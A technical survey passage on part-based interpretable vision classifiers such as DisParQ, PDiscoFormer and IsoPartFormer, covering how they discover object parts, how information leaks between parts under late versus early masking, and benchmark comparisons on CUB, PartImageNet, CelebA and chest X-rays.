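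This requires another set of labels, for attributes, which CUB has but most collections of images don't. The attribute predictions also need to be checked separately from the model's attention. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) shows a small olive bird on which the model's attention falls on the correct region for all 12 parts. The model correctly predicts the black eye and black legs, but for the back, nape and beak it predicts a wrong attribute with a probability of at least 0.97.

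## DisParQ: part concepts learned without class labels

DisParQ learns both its parts and a code for each part's appearance without part, attribute or class labels, whereas part-linked attributes need labels. Pardyl and colleagues call the parts "concepts". DisParQ assigns a concept to every location in a photograph, so some concepts mark background instead of a piece of the object.

Class labels are used only after DisParQ has learned its part concepts, to train a simple classifier that predicts the class from DisParQ's output. People still influence what DisParQ learns by choosing the training photographs. Pardyl and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset, using only photographs of birds for the CUB model.

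### From a photograph to at most 16 concepts

DisParQ starts from a frozen DINOv2 vision transformer, which turns a photograph into a 16 by 16 grid of vectors and one summary vector for the whole image. DisParQ combines the grids from the last four layers. A pretrained module then enlarges the result to 32 by 32 locations, using the photograph to locate the edges.

DisParQ then divides each location among a bank of 1,024 prototypes, using the same distance-based shares as PDiscoNet. It scores each concept by its average share over the photograph and keeps the 16 with the highest scores. It then recomputes the shares among those 16 and gives each location entirely to the concept with the largest share. A chosen concept can end up with no location, so some photographs have fewer than 16 concepts.

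In a bank this large, a few prototypes could be chosen everywhere while the rest go unused. Training therefore balances how often the prototypes are chosen and replaces rarely chosen ones with features from the current images. It also uses penalties adapted from PDiscoFormer to keep the regions coherent and distinct.

### A code for what the part looks like

A part map shows where the head is, and part evidence shows how much the head counted, but neither shows what the model registered about this particular head. A system could learn a separate prototype for every kind of head, but then no head concept would be shared between species. DisParQ instead keeps one prototype for the concept and records how each example differs from it. It averages the features of the region into a vector $\bar{z}$ and subtracts the prototype $w$, after scaling both to length 1:

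$$r = \frac{\bar{z}}{\lVert\bar{z}\rVert} - \frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

DisParQ then turns the difference $r$ into a short code called the attribute. A learned projection maps $r$ to 768 numbers, which DisParQ splits into 16 groups. For each group, it picks the closest of the 64 learned entries in this concept's list, so the attribute consists of 16 list positions.

This invented example uses two numbers, one per group, and no projection. The prototype for "head" is (1, 0). The first list contains −0.25 and 0, and the second contains 0, 0.3 and 0.6.

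| Head of a | Average features | Difference from prototype | Nearest entries | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah sparrow | (0.80, 0.60) | (−0.20, 0.60) | −0.25 and 0.6 | 1, 3 |
| Song sparrow | (0.96, 0.28) | (−0.04, 0.28) | 0 and 0.3 | 2, 2 |

Both regions count as the same part, and the codes record that they look different.

In Pardyl and colleagues' examples, the attributes distinguish different kinds of the same concept. The four beaks with attributes closest to those of an evening grosbeak's beak all belong to evening grosbeaks, and the grilles closest to that of a Mercedes C-Class also come from C-Classes. Removing the attributes from an already trained bank of concepts lowered classification accuracy on PartImageNet by 12.2 percentage points. Replacing the 16 list positions with a single choice from 64 entries lowered it by only 1.7 points, so a very short code can hold most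 of the detail that helps classification.

This answers the complaint about part maps only by giving examples. A user can see which other beaks the model encodes the same way, but the code has no name and doesn't show whether the beaks are alike in colour or shape. DINOv2's features already separate species to some extent, as Pardyl and colleagues point out, so the grosbeak's code might identify the species instead of describing anything visible on its beak.

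### Rebuilding the summary vector

The last component is a decoder, a small transformer that has to reproduce DINOv2's summary vector from the concepts and attributes. At each location, its input is the sum of three learned vectors:

$$t_u = e_{p_u} + q_{p_u} + \text{PE}_u$$

Here $p_u$ is the concept at location $u$, $e$ is a vector for that concept, $q$ is the attribute and PE encodes the position. The training loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the decoder's output and the real summary vector. Training first lets the attributes vary continuously while the concepts form, then freezes the prototypes and learns the codes.

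The decoder receives nothing else from the photograph. Naming 16 concepts out of 1,024 takes 160 bits, the map of 1,024 locations takes 4,096 bits, and the 16 attributes take 96 bits each. That makes 5,792 bits, or less than a kilobyte. (The lists of attribute entries, which are the same for all photographs, contain about 50 million learned numbers.)

### How much accuracy the codes keep

To test how much information the decoder's output retains, Pardyl and colleagues used class labels to train one linear classifier on that output and another on DINOv2's summary vector. The table also includes two of the prototype systems on the same frozen backbone. ProtoQuant is included without its classification stage, so its concepts are also learned without class labels, while PIP-Net was fully trained with them.

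| Input to the linear classifier | ImageNet | CUB | Stanford Cars | Stanford Dogs | Oxford Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 summary vector | 83.4% | 90.4% | 93.2% | 88.6% | 99.7% |
| DisParQ | 83.2% | 89.4% | 91.0% | 87.8% | 99.7% |
| ProtoQuant, without class labels | | 80.1% | 87.0% | 82.2% | 99.7% |
| PIP-Net, with class labels | | 88.9% | 91.4% | 87.1% | 99.6% |

DisParQ loses almost no accuracy on ImageNet and at most 2.2 points on the fine-grained datasets. PIP-Net is slightly more accurate on cars. Its lead is larger when the classifier looks up the most similar training images (88.9% to 85.5% on CUB and 87.3% to 83.4% on cars).

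DisParQ can also classify accurately when its concepts match the annotated parts poorly. When Pardyl and colleagues allowed 4 concepts per photograph instead of 16, accuracy on PartImageNet rose by half a percentage point, but the overlap between concepts and annotated parts fell from 35.9% to 20.6%.

### Part quality on PartImageNet and CUB

DisParQ came first on 7 of 10 PartImageNet measures among the systems that learned their concepts without class labels. This table shows five of the 10, and DisParQ leads on two of them.

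| Measure | DisParQ | ProtoQuant, without class labels | PIP-Net, without class labels | PDiscoFormer, 50 parts, with class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 35.9 | 33.7 | 29.0 | 29.1 |
| Consistency | 16.3 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| Purity | 81.5 | 82.1 | 68.5 | 54.9 |
| ARI within each image | 26.3 | 28.4 | 19.1 | 28.8 |
| Impurity (lower is better) | 0.385 | 0.514 | 0.376 | 0.505 |

Overlap matches concepts to annotated parts separately in each image, so a different concept can match the head each time. Consistency is stricter because it matches each annotated part to a single concept, the one that overlaps the part best across all images where the part or the concept appears. Purity is the share of object locations whose annotated part is the most common one for their concept. Impurity measures how far a typical concept spreads over several parts or the background.

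DisParQ's consistency is the best in the table but still low. One reason is that its bank divides a part among many concepts. One of its wing concepts appears at a visible size in 191 of CUB's 5,794 test photographs, or about 3%. A concept that falls on the heads of four-legged animals appears in 64 of 3,614 PartImageNet photographs, and the five classes it appears in most often are all cats. The choice of concept therefore gives some information about the kind of animal, so identifying the part and identifying the class are less separate than the design suggests.

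A longer list of prototypes makes this worse. Increasing the number from 1,024 to 8,192 raised purity by 4 points but lowered consistency by 10.5. Purity doesn't penalise splitting a part into many concepts, which also gives DisParQ an advantage over PDiscoFormer, which has 50 parts. Consistency penalises a head detector that works on both dogs and birds, because PartImageNet counts their heads as different parts. That may partly explain PDiscoFormer's very low score.

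On CUB, PDiscoFormer with 16 parts clearly outperforms DisParQ on several measures. Its error in predicting the marked body points was 2.87% of the image size, against 9.36% for DisParQ and 15.50% for always guessing the average position. Its NMI was also higher, 65.6 versus 44.9, even after Pardyl and colleagues merged concepts that mostly fall on the same part. PDiscoFormer had the benefit of class labels and larger photographs. DisParQ scored higher on the version of purity used for prototypes, 54.5% versus 40.4%, but PDiscoFormer reached 64.3% with eight parts. Pardyl and colleagues didn't compare DisParQ with MPAE, which also finds bird parts without class labels.

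Some of DisParQ's low scores come from the annotations. Its worst failures on PartImageNet are close-ups in which a head fills the frame. DisParQ divides the head into regions such as the snout, eyes and ears, but the dataset has only one label for all of them.

The concepts also have no names. Pardyl and colleagues tried to name them automatically, using an image-text model and a vocabulary of about 102,000 entries. For the model trained on PartImageNet, the chosen names identified the correct part label only 23% of the time, and 22% when the naming method also had access to the attributes. On photographs labelled with whole objects, adding the attributes raised the figure from 41% to 62%. The attributes seem to carry more information about the kind of object than about the part.

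### Finding the same part in other images

If a concept means the same thing in every image, it should help find a part in new photographs. Pardyl and colleagues built a retrieval benchmark to test this. They describe each annotated region by the share of its locations assigned to each concept, then rank the regions of all other images by cosine similarity to it.

Suppose two-thirds of a head belongs to concept 12 and one-third to concept 40. A second head that belongs entirely to concept 12 has a similarity of 0.89 to the first. A wing that is one-sixth concept 40 and five-sixths concept 7 has a similarity of 0.09 to the first head. But a third head that contains neither concept 12 nor concept 40 would have a similarity of 0, lower than the wing's.

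The benchmark measures how often the top result is the same part, and the mean average precision (mAP), which is high only if nearly all regions with the same part rank near the top. As a control, Pardyl and colleagues include a ranking based only on which part labels tend to occur together. On PartImageNet, this amounts to ranking by the broad kind of object without using the identity of the part.

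| System | PartImageNet, top result | PartImageNet, mAP | CUB, top result | CUB, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 79.7% | 30.5 | 36.8% | 9.3 |
| ProtoQuant, without class labels | 79.2% | 22.7 | 30.9% | 8.2 |
| PIP-Net, without class labels | 66.6% | 27.0 | 29.8% | 9.4 |
| PDiscoFormer, with class labels | 71.8% | 45.9 | 45.8% | 38.6 |
| Control | 43.9% | 44.7 | 22.7% | 22.9 |
| Random order | 4.6% | 4.9 | 7.1% | 7.1 |

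DisParQ's top result is usually right on PartImageNet, and far more often than the control's. Its full ranking is worse than the control's on both datasets, and barely better than random on CUB. This would be expected if each part is split among many concepts, because the nearest match would share a concept with the query but most other examples of the part would not. PDiscoFormer's short list works much better for finding every wing in a collection.

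DisParQ's mAP rose to 57.3 on PartImageNet and 28.1 on CUB when it used the attributes to rank regions that share a concept. The other systems have no attributes, so these scores aren't directly comparable with theirs.

### Sparse autoencoders on patch features

A sparse autoencoder is another way to learn concepts from frozen features without labels. It approximates each vector in the feature map by a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

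$$z \approx b + \sum_n a_n d_n, \qquad a_n \ge 0$$

Most of the amounts $a_n$ are zero. *CFM* (2026) encodes each patch vector from CLIP's image encoder separately, so each concept gets its own map.

The maps can overlap, so a patch at the edge of a wing might contain 0.7 of "wing" and 0.4 of "striped", whereas DisParQ must assign it a single concept. But the amounts are harder to interpret, because 0.5 of "wheel" could mean an unusual wheel or a patch that contains only part of one. DisParQ separates these cases by using its map for location and its attribute for appearance.

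On PartImageNet, DisParQ reached a consistency of 16.3, compared with 12.4 for CFM and at most 9.8 for the three autoencoders that Pardyl and colleagues trained on DINOv2 patches. These scores were measured with a limit of 16 concepts per image, which suits DisParQ. When CFM was allowed 128, its concepts covered individual parts better than DisParQ's but were still less consistent.

DisParQ reached 89.2% accuracy on PartImageNet and the most accurate autoencoder 85.6%, but this gap is weak evidence about the quality of DisParQ's concepts because the two methods rebuild different vectors. The autoencoder rebuilds patch vectors, and a classifier given the average of the original patch vectors reaches only 85.7%. DisParQ rebuilds the summary vector, which gives 89.3% in its original form. Both methods therefore lose about 0.1 points compared with using the original vectors.

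### Deleting a concept from the description

DisParQ's decoder mixes all the locations, so the class score isn't a sum of part evidence. To estimate how much a concept mattered, Pardyl and colleagues delete it from the description, reassign its locations to the strongest of the remaining concepts, run the decoder again and record how far the predicted class's score drops. They then divide each drop by the sum of all the drops, ignoring concepts whose deletion raised the score.

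Take a sparrow that the classifier calls a song sparrow with a score of 9.0 (the numbers are invented).

| Deleted concept | New score | Drop | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 6.0 | 3.0 | 60% |
| Breast | 8.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| Fence | 8.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| Head | 9.8 | −0.8 | None |

DisParQ can show the fence as a separate concept, whereas PDiscoNet has no separate evidence for the background. But the shares don't show that the head counted against the answer. In the 25 photographs that Pardyl and colleagues show, the four most important concepts account for 56% to 100% of the total drop. For a blue jay, the head and wing account for 81%.

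The test shows how the decoder and the classifier use the codes. They receive nothing else from the photograph, so any change in the score must come from the edit. The size of the change still depends on what replaces the deleted part, since deleting the tail may turn its locations into wing. If either the tail or the breast is enough to identify the species, deleting one of them may hardly lower the score, even though the decoder uses both.

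The test can't show that the tail's code came from the tail, because the photograph and its frozen features don't change. Deleting the code also deletes any information about the head that had leaked into it. DisParQ assigns each location to one concept, but the features at that location can still contain information about other parts. The average used to compute each attribute can also leak information, because it gives some weight to locations outside the displayed region. Pardyl and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

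Leakage from DINOv2 is likely. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* reports that in pretrained vision transformers, the features of one part encode information about the whole object. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), which applies sparse autoencoders to DINOv2, describes "Elsewhere" concepts that help to recognise an object but respond everywhere except on it. Such a concept could only work if the background vectors contain information about the object. Tomczyk and colleagues found that several part-based transformer classifiers depend heavily on leaked evidence, but they didn't test DisParQ. Painting over the tail in the photograph and running the whole system again would show directly whether the head's code changes.

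## Testing whether a part's features describe only that part

In their introduction, van der Klis and colleagues say PDiscoNet's part maps have an advantage over post-hoc heatmaps because a user can be "more certain" that the model uses only the marked regions. They withdraw this claim in their conclusion because information leaks in from neighbouring parts and the background.

Neither accuracy nor NMI can measure this leakage. A direct test has to check what a part vector contains, for example by trying to predict the wing's colour from the head's features.

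### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Researchers had already found a related problem in concept bottleneck models. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, graded arthritis in knee X-rays with models that had only one concept each. Their jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, while models that received the true value of the concept had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. The predicted concept must therefore have contained information about the grade that the true concept doesn't. On CUB, heatmaps for the concept "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. (Margeloiu and colleagues warn that heatmaps may be poorly suited to these models.)

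Leakage also occurs when the network learns its concepts before it is trained on the task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. A second network was then trained to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept scores. The true value of both concepts was "no" for every image, which gives no clue to whether a digit is odd or even, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time. It was right 69% of the time. The scores are probabilities, and a digit that looks slightly more like a four gets a slightly higher score for "is a four". These small differences helped the second network identify the digit.

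Rounding every score to yes or no before predicting the class, as in the "hard" models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes, may not fully solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about the images.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, separates two forms of leakage. If $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's representation of concept $i$, $C_i$ its true value and $Y$ the class, they are

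$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $I$ is shared information, as in NMI. In the first, the representation of one concept reveals too much about another concept $j$, and in the second it reveals too much about the class. Both definitions allow for natural correlation. If black wings usually go with a black head, a "black wings" score may reveal something about the head without any leakage.

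These definitions concern what can be inferred from a score, not which pixels it came from. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested which pixels matter by blacking out one region of a CUB photograph at a time. Covering the part that a concept describes changed the predicted probability by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. They conclude that the model infers the colour of a bird's tail, for example, from the head and body.

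Raman and colleagues also tested artificial images in which the shape at one location gave no information about the shapes elsewhere. By searching for harmful changes outside a shape's own location, they could still shift the predictions of seven-layer networks by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, so correlations between body parts can't be the only cause. Deeper networks were easier to mislead, even when the receptive field stayed the same size.

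### Masking late and masking early

Whether a mask stops leakage depends on when the model applies it. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, compared two options:

$$\text{late: } y = g\big(h(x)\odot m\big) \qquad\qquad \text{early: } y = g\big(h(x\odot m)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $h$ the backbone, $g$ the classifier, and $m$ a mask that is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere. Late masking runs the backbone on the whole photograph and then discards the vectors outside the bird. Early masking removes the background before running the backbone. PDiscoNet, PDiscoFormer and most prototype systems use a form of late masking.

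The classifiers were trained on CUB and tested on the same birds pasted onto other backgrounds. The two backbones in the table are similar in size.

| Backbone | No mask | Late mask | Early mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, frozen | 65.96% | 77.95% | 80.10% |
| ConvNeXt, retrained | 76.20% | 78.42% | 87.01% |
| Vision transformer, frozen | 76.55% | 76.55% | 86.93% |
| Vision transformer, retrained | 68.36% | 74.76% | 88.81% |

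Discarding every background vector made no difference to accuracy with the frozen transformer. The vectors on the bird evidently contained enough information about the background to mislead the classifier just as often. Doing the same with the frozen convolutional network helped much more, as expected if its vectors depend mainly on nearby pixels.

Information can also move from the object into the background. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) describes patches in uninformative areas whose vectors represent the class of the whole image instead of the patches' own content. Newer transformers have register tokens, extra vectors that don't correspond to any location in the image, where the network can store this information. In the largest models, these tokens may not be enough to keep it out of the background patches.

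In a transformer, early masking works by blocking attention. Before the softmax turns the comparison of patches $i$ and $j$ into a weight, the model adds a number $M_{ij}$ to it:

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if patches } i \text{ and } j \text{ may exchange information} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an image has two head patches and two wing patches, all equally similar. Without a mask, each head patch draws a quarter of its new vector from each of the four patches. With a mask that separates the parts, it draws half from each head patch and nothing from the wing patches. The mask applies in every layer, so information can't pass between the parts indirectly either.

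*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* uses this kind of mask to keep out the background. PDiscoFormer finds the parts, the model merges them into one mask, and a second transformer classifies the image from the patches inside the mask. With both models using eight parts, accuracy on the birds with swapped backgrounds was 86.2%, compared with 76.8% for PDiscoFormer.

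Early masking also made deleting a part more effective. One of the spurious parts that the model learned from photographs of cats and dogs marked indoor surroundings, and removing it raised accuracy on the hardest group of images from 78.8% to 81.7%. On chest X-rays, removing the least helpful part improved results for the hardest group with early masking but made no difference with PDiscoFormer. Deleting a late-masked part can leave much of its information in the vectors of the remaining parts.

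Merging the parts, however, lets the head and wing exchange information freely. Preventing that requires a separate mask for each part.

### Part specificity

*Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, by Aniraj and four colleagues, measures leakage between parts of the same object. (Metonymy is referring to a thing by something closely connected with it, as in "the crown" for a monarchy.) They took part masks from PDiscoFormer and computed each part vector with both late and early masking, using the same frozen backbone. For each part, they then trained a linear classifier to predict the attributes of all the parts from that part's vector alone.

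Head features should predict head attributes better than wing features do. Part specificity (PS) is the size of this advantage. For an annotated part $g$,

$$\text{PS}_g = \frac{1}{|K_g^+|}\sum_{k\in K_g^+}\text{mAP}_g^k \;-\; \frac{1}{|K_g^-|}\sum_{k\in K_g^-}\text{mAP}_g^k$$

where $K_g^+$ contains the discovered parts that match $g$ and $K_g^-$ contains all the others. The mean average precision, $\text{mAP}_g^k$, is high if the classifier for part $k$ ranks images that have an attribute of $g$ above images that don't. The final score is the average over the annotated parts. Here is an invented example with two parts.

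| Attributes to predict | Features used | mAP, late masking | mAP, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Head | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Head | Wing | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Wing | Wing | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Wing | Head | 0.35 | 0.31 |

With late masking, the correct part leads by 0.02 for the head and 0.01 for the wing, so PS is 0.015. With early masking, the leads are 0.08 and 0.04, and PS is 0.06. The correct part predicts about equally well in both cases, but the wrong part predicts worse with early masking because its features no longer contain information from the rest of the bird.

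A low score with late masking can come from natural correlations between parts as well as from leakage. Crows have black heads and black wings, so an accurate description of a crow's head also predicts the colour of its wings. With early masking, one part's vector can't contain anything from another part, so the score shows how large the advantage can be without leakage. Natural correlations affect both scores, so the gap between them is evidence of leakage.

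These are the results for five transformers. DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2, and MAE learned by restoring hidden patches.

| Backbone | CUB, late | CUB, early | CelebA, late | CelebA, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINO | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

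With late masking, the features of the wrong part were almost as good as those of the right one on both datasets. Early masking raised PS for every backbone, between 4-fold and 15-fold on CelebA. On CUB the increase ranged from nearly 4-fold with DINOv3 to about 1.2-fold with MAE, so the evidence for leakage between bird parts is weaker for some backbones than for others.

The datasets differ mainly because of their attributes. Many of CUB's are colours, and the colour of a bird's head is a good predictor of the colour of its wings. In CelebA, knowing that someone is wearing a hat does little to help predict whether they are smiling. Isolation therefore can't raise PS very far on CUB, because much of the information that the head's features contain about the wing comes from the head's own appearance.

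Backbones designed or trained to keep information local did only slightly better with late masking. SelfPatch had the highest late-masked score on CUB, at 0.047. SAM, which learned from object outlines, had the highest on CelebA, at 0.094, but scored only 0.017 on CUB. Aniraj and colleagues suspect that SAM's training images contained many faces.

Part specificity can show that the head's features contain information about the wing, but not that a bird classifier uses it. PDiscoFormer seems to depend on such information, since Tomczyk and colleagues found that its accuracy on CUB fell by 33 percentage points when they encoded each part in isolation.

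### Finding the right place in a chest X-ray

Part specificity requires each attribute to belong to a fixed part. This works for beak shape, but a lung lesion can be almost anywhere in the lungs. For chest X-rays, Aniraj and colleagues instead checked whether the part that most strongly indicated a finding was in the right place.

They used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 X-rays with labels for 14 findings, and a smaller set in which radiologists had outlined the relevant areas. For each X-ray that shows finding $a$, they took the part $k_a^*$ that gave $a$ the highest score. The most predictive part overlap (MPPO) is the share of these X-rays in which that part touches the radiologists' outline:

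$$\text{MPPO}_a = \frac{\big|\{s\in S_a : M_{k_a^*}(s)\cap G_a(s)\neq\emptyset\}\big|}{|S_a|}$$

Here $S_a$ is the set of X-rays that show the finding, $M$ is the part's mask and $G_a$ is the outline. If the most predictive part touches the outline in 4 of 10 X-rays, the score is 0.4.

For RAD-DINO, a transformer trained on chest X-rays, the average over ten findings was 0.53 with late masking and 0.62 with early masking. So in nearly half the cases, the late-masked part that best predicted a disease didn't touch the diseased area. This could happen if the model recognises a collapsed lung by the drainage tube that doctors insert to treat it.

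With early masking, the overlap rose from 0.40 to 0.90 for collapsed lungs and fell from 0.43 to 0.36 for lung lesions. Every score reported for collapsed lungs is a multiple of 0.1, which suggests that there were only about ten such X-rays. The average is more reliable than either result.

The test is also lenient, since touching the outline at a single point is enough. Large parts will score well more easily than small ones. This shouldn't explain the rise from 0.53 to 0.62, because both versions used the same kind of masks, but it matters for models that learn their own masks.

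### A two-stage model

Aniraj and colleagues then trained a model that finds the parts and isolates them at the same time. It learns from attribute labels, without part labels.

The first stage is a modified PDiscoFormer with a frozen backbone. From each part vector, it computes a score $S_{c,k}$ for every attribute $c$, and then lets the parts compete to predict it:

$$\hat{y}_c = \sum_k W_{c,k}\,S_{c,k}, \qquad W_{c,k} = \frac{\exp(S_{c,k})}{\sum_j \exp(S_{c,j})}$$

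If "black beak" scores 3 at the head and 0 at the wing and tail, the weights are about 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05, and the result is 2.7. The head then receives most of the training signal for this attribute, so training favours a head mask that covers the evidence.

The second stage is another transformer, which processes the original patches again. Each part has its own copy of the summary and register tokens. The attention mask lets these tokens exchange information only with that part's patches, so the network processes the parts in parallel without them affecting each other. The second stage predicts the attributes in the same way as the first, and training uses both sets of predictions.

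### Soft, hard and straight-through masks

The first stage produces soft masks, which might assign a patch 90% to the head and 10% to the wing. Soft masks are easy to train because a small change in the mask produces a small change in the prediction, but they let some information leak between parts. Hard masks stop the leakage by assigning each patch entirely to the part with the largest share, but they make it hard to use the second stage's errors to improve the first. The second stage receives no information from patches outside a mask, so training can shrink a part that is too large but can't expand one that is too small.

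The straight-through version combines the two:

$$H = \text{sg}(H_{\text{hard}}) + H_{\text{soft}} - \text{sg}(H_{\text{soft}})$$

$H_{\text{hard}}$ and $H_{\text{soft}}$ are the outputs with hard and soft masks, and sg means that a quantity is treated as a constant during training. The last two terms cancel, so the model's output is exactly that of the hard masks. But only the middle term can change when the mask adjustments are calculated, so training makes the adjustments that would improve the soft version.

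| Version | CUB ARI | CUB NMI | CelebA ARI | CelebA NMI | X-ray overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 50.27 | 62.03 | 49.46 | 57.50 | 0.58 |
| Two stages, soft masks | 41.95 | 59.72 | 69.38 | 81.26 | 0.28 |
| Two stages, hard masks | 71.01 | 67.32 | 80.34 | 79.44 | 0.56 |
| Two stages, straight-through | 73.93 | 70.85 | 97.51 | 94.49 | 0.76 |

The straight-through masks gave the best parts on every measure. They also raised part specificity from 0.035 to 0.056 on CUB and from 0.017 to 0.167 on CelebA.

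Soft masks did worse than having no second stage on CUB and on the X-rays. Aniraj and colleagues attribute this to leakage, which removes the reason to learn a complete part. If a small patch of the head already contains information about the rest of the bird, the mask doesn't have to cover the whole head. When a part is isolated, anything outside the mask is lost, so the mask has to grow until it includes all the evidence. On faces, however, soft masks found better parts than the first stage alone and matched the part specificity of the straight-through version.

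The X-ray result needs a similar qualification. Overlap rose from 0.56 with hard masks to 0.76 with straight-through masks, but both isolate the parts equally strictly, so the gain must come from better masks rather than isolation alone. In the examples, the straight-through version marked both lungs, while the other versions tended to mark only the left. Some of the gain may come from covering a larger area, since larger parts touch the outlines more often.

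With the annotated points merged in the same way, PDiscoFormer's ARI on CUB was 47.76 and MPAE's was 44.90. Neither system used attribute labels, whereas the two-stage model learned from attributes grouped by the same body parts as the merged points. The two-stage model also used a new version of the orthogonality penalty, which lets all the parts of a bird share some features, such as an overall colour, and only requires their differences from the average to be distinct. With the old penalty, its ARI on CUB was 62.34.

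Even with early masking, information about other parts could leak through the shape of a mask. The first stage processes the whole photograph before it produces the masks, so the shape of the head mask could depend on the wing. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* cites earlier work in which models that learned to select image regions encoded the class in which regions they selected. Penalties that keep the parts coherent should make this harder, but they don't rule it out.

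### What isolation costs

The two-stage model takes roughly twice as much computation. On one graphics card, it processed 143 images per second, compared with 310 for the first stage alone. It can also be less accurate, as these scores for predicting attributes and X-ray findings show.

| Version | CUB (mAP) | CelebA (mAP) | CheXpert (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stage model | 34.7 | 72.0 | 87.6 |
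| Two-stage model, isolated parts only | 34.2 | 63.5 | 81.0 |
| Two-stage model, both stages added | 36.3 | 73.9 | 88.4 |

AUROC is the chance, in percent, that the model ranks a random X-ray with the finding above one without it. Isolation barely lowered performance on birds, but lowered it by 8.5 points on faces and 6.6 on X-rays. Adding the scores of the two stages more than made up for the loss. The first stage's scores come from late-masked features, though, so the combined answer again depends on leaked information, and only the second stage's contribution can be reliably traced to a location in the image. Aniraj and colleagues nonetheless present the combination as a way to avoid choosing between accuracy and interpretability.

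We should expect some loss of accuracy if the parts don't contain everything the task requires. Espinosa Zarlenga makes this point to defend leakage in concept bottleneck models. A model whose concepts don't include "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles unless extra information gets through. He calls such leakage benign if the model still responds properly when a user corrects its concepts. He shows that training can encourage this by also penalising wrong answers the model gives with the corrected concepts.

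This defence is reasonable if a user mainly wants to correct a model's mistakes, but it helps less if they want to know which part caused them.

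## IsoPartFormer: encoding each part alone

The most direct way to find out which part caused a decision is to remove each part and see what changes. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) provides a dataset for this test, made up of computer-drawn birds of 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The drawing program can redraw any bird without its tail and leave everything else the same. Many training images also lack some parts, so a tailless bird isn't an unusual input for a classifier trained on them. Hesse and colleagues rank the five parts by the importance an explanation gives them, then compare this ranking with one based on how far the class score falls when each part is removed. An explanation scores 1 if the rankings agree, 0.5 if they are unrelated, and 0 if one is the reverse of the other.

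ProtoPNet scored 0.24, which is worse than no relation at all. But Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński found an error in the published code (*Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, 2024). With the error fixed, ProtoPNet scored 0.75, close to the best methods in the original comparison, and 0.83 when they used its similarity maps instead of the boxes drawn from them. However, Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet had matched to prototypes, and only 510 showed any of the same parts as their prototype. About a quarter touched no part of the bird.

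Researchers still use the benchmark, for example to test prototype models in *Tell me why* (2025) and heatmaps in *ConEx* (2026). But nobody can redraw a photograph of a real sparrow without its tail, so Tomczyk and colleagues test classifiers on real photographs by controlling which patches the network receives. They call this an isolation audit, and they built IsoPartFormer to pass it.

### Taking away the rest of the photograph

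For each region shown in a classifier's explanation, the audit deletes all other patches from the transformer's input and encodes the region alone. It then combines the regions using the classifier's usual rule. In a second version, Tomczyk and colleagues also retrain the classification layers and the last four backbone layers on isolated regions.

One of the classifiers they tested, SOP, already encodes its regions separately. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, designed it to choose up to 20 groups of patches for each image, using class labels but no part labels. A frozen backbone scores each group with the rest of the image set to zero, and the final score is a weighted sum:

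$$f(x) = \sum_i c_i\, h(g_i \odot x)$$

Here $g_i$ is the mask of group $i$, $h$ is the backbone and $c_i$ is the group's weight. You and your colleagues prove that groups can represent features that matter only in combination, which a sum over single features can't. You also checked whether the masks alone reveal the class, and a network trained only on them did no better than chance. However, SOP chooses groups separately for each image, so "group 3" has no fixed meaning and nobody can name it.

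These are the accuracies on CUB:

| System | Backbone | As trained | Isolated | Retrained under isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDiscoFormer | ViT-B | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | ViT-B | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |
| ProtoPNet | CaiT-XXS | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoViT | CaiT-XXS | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| SOP | ViT-B | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

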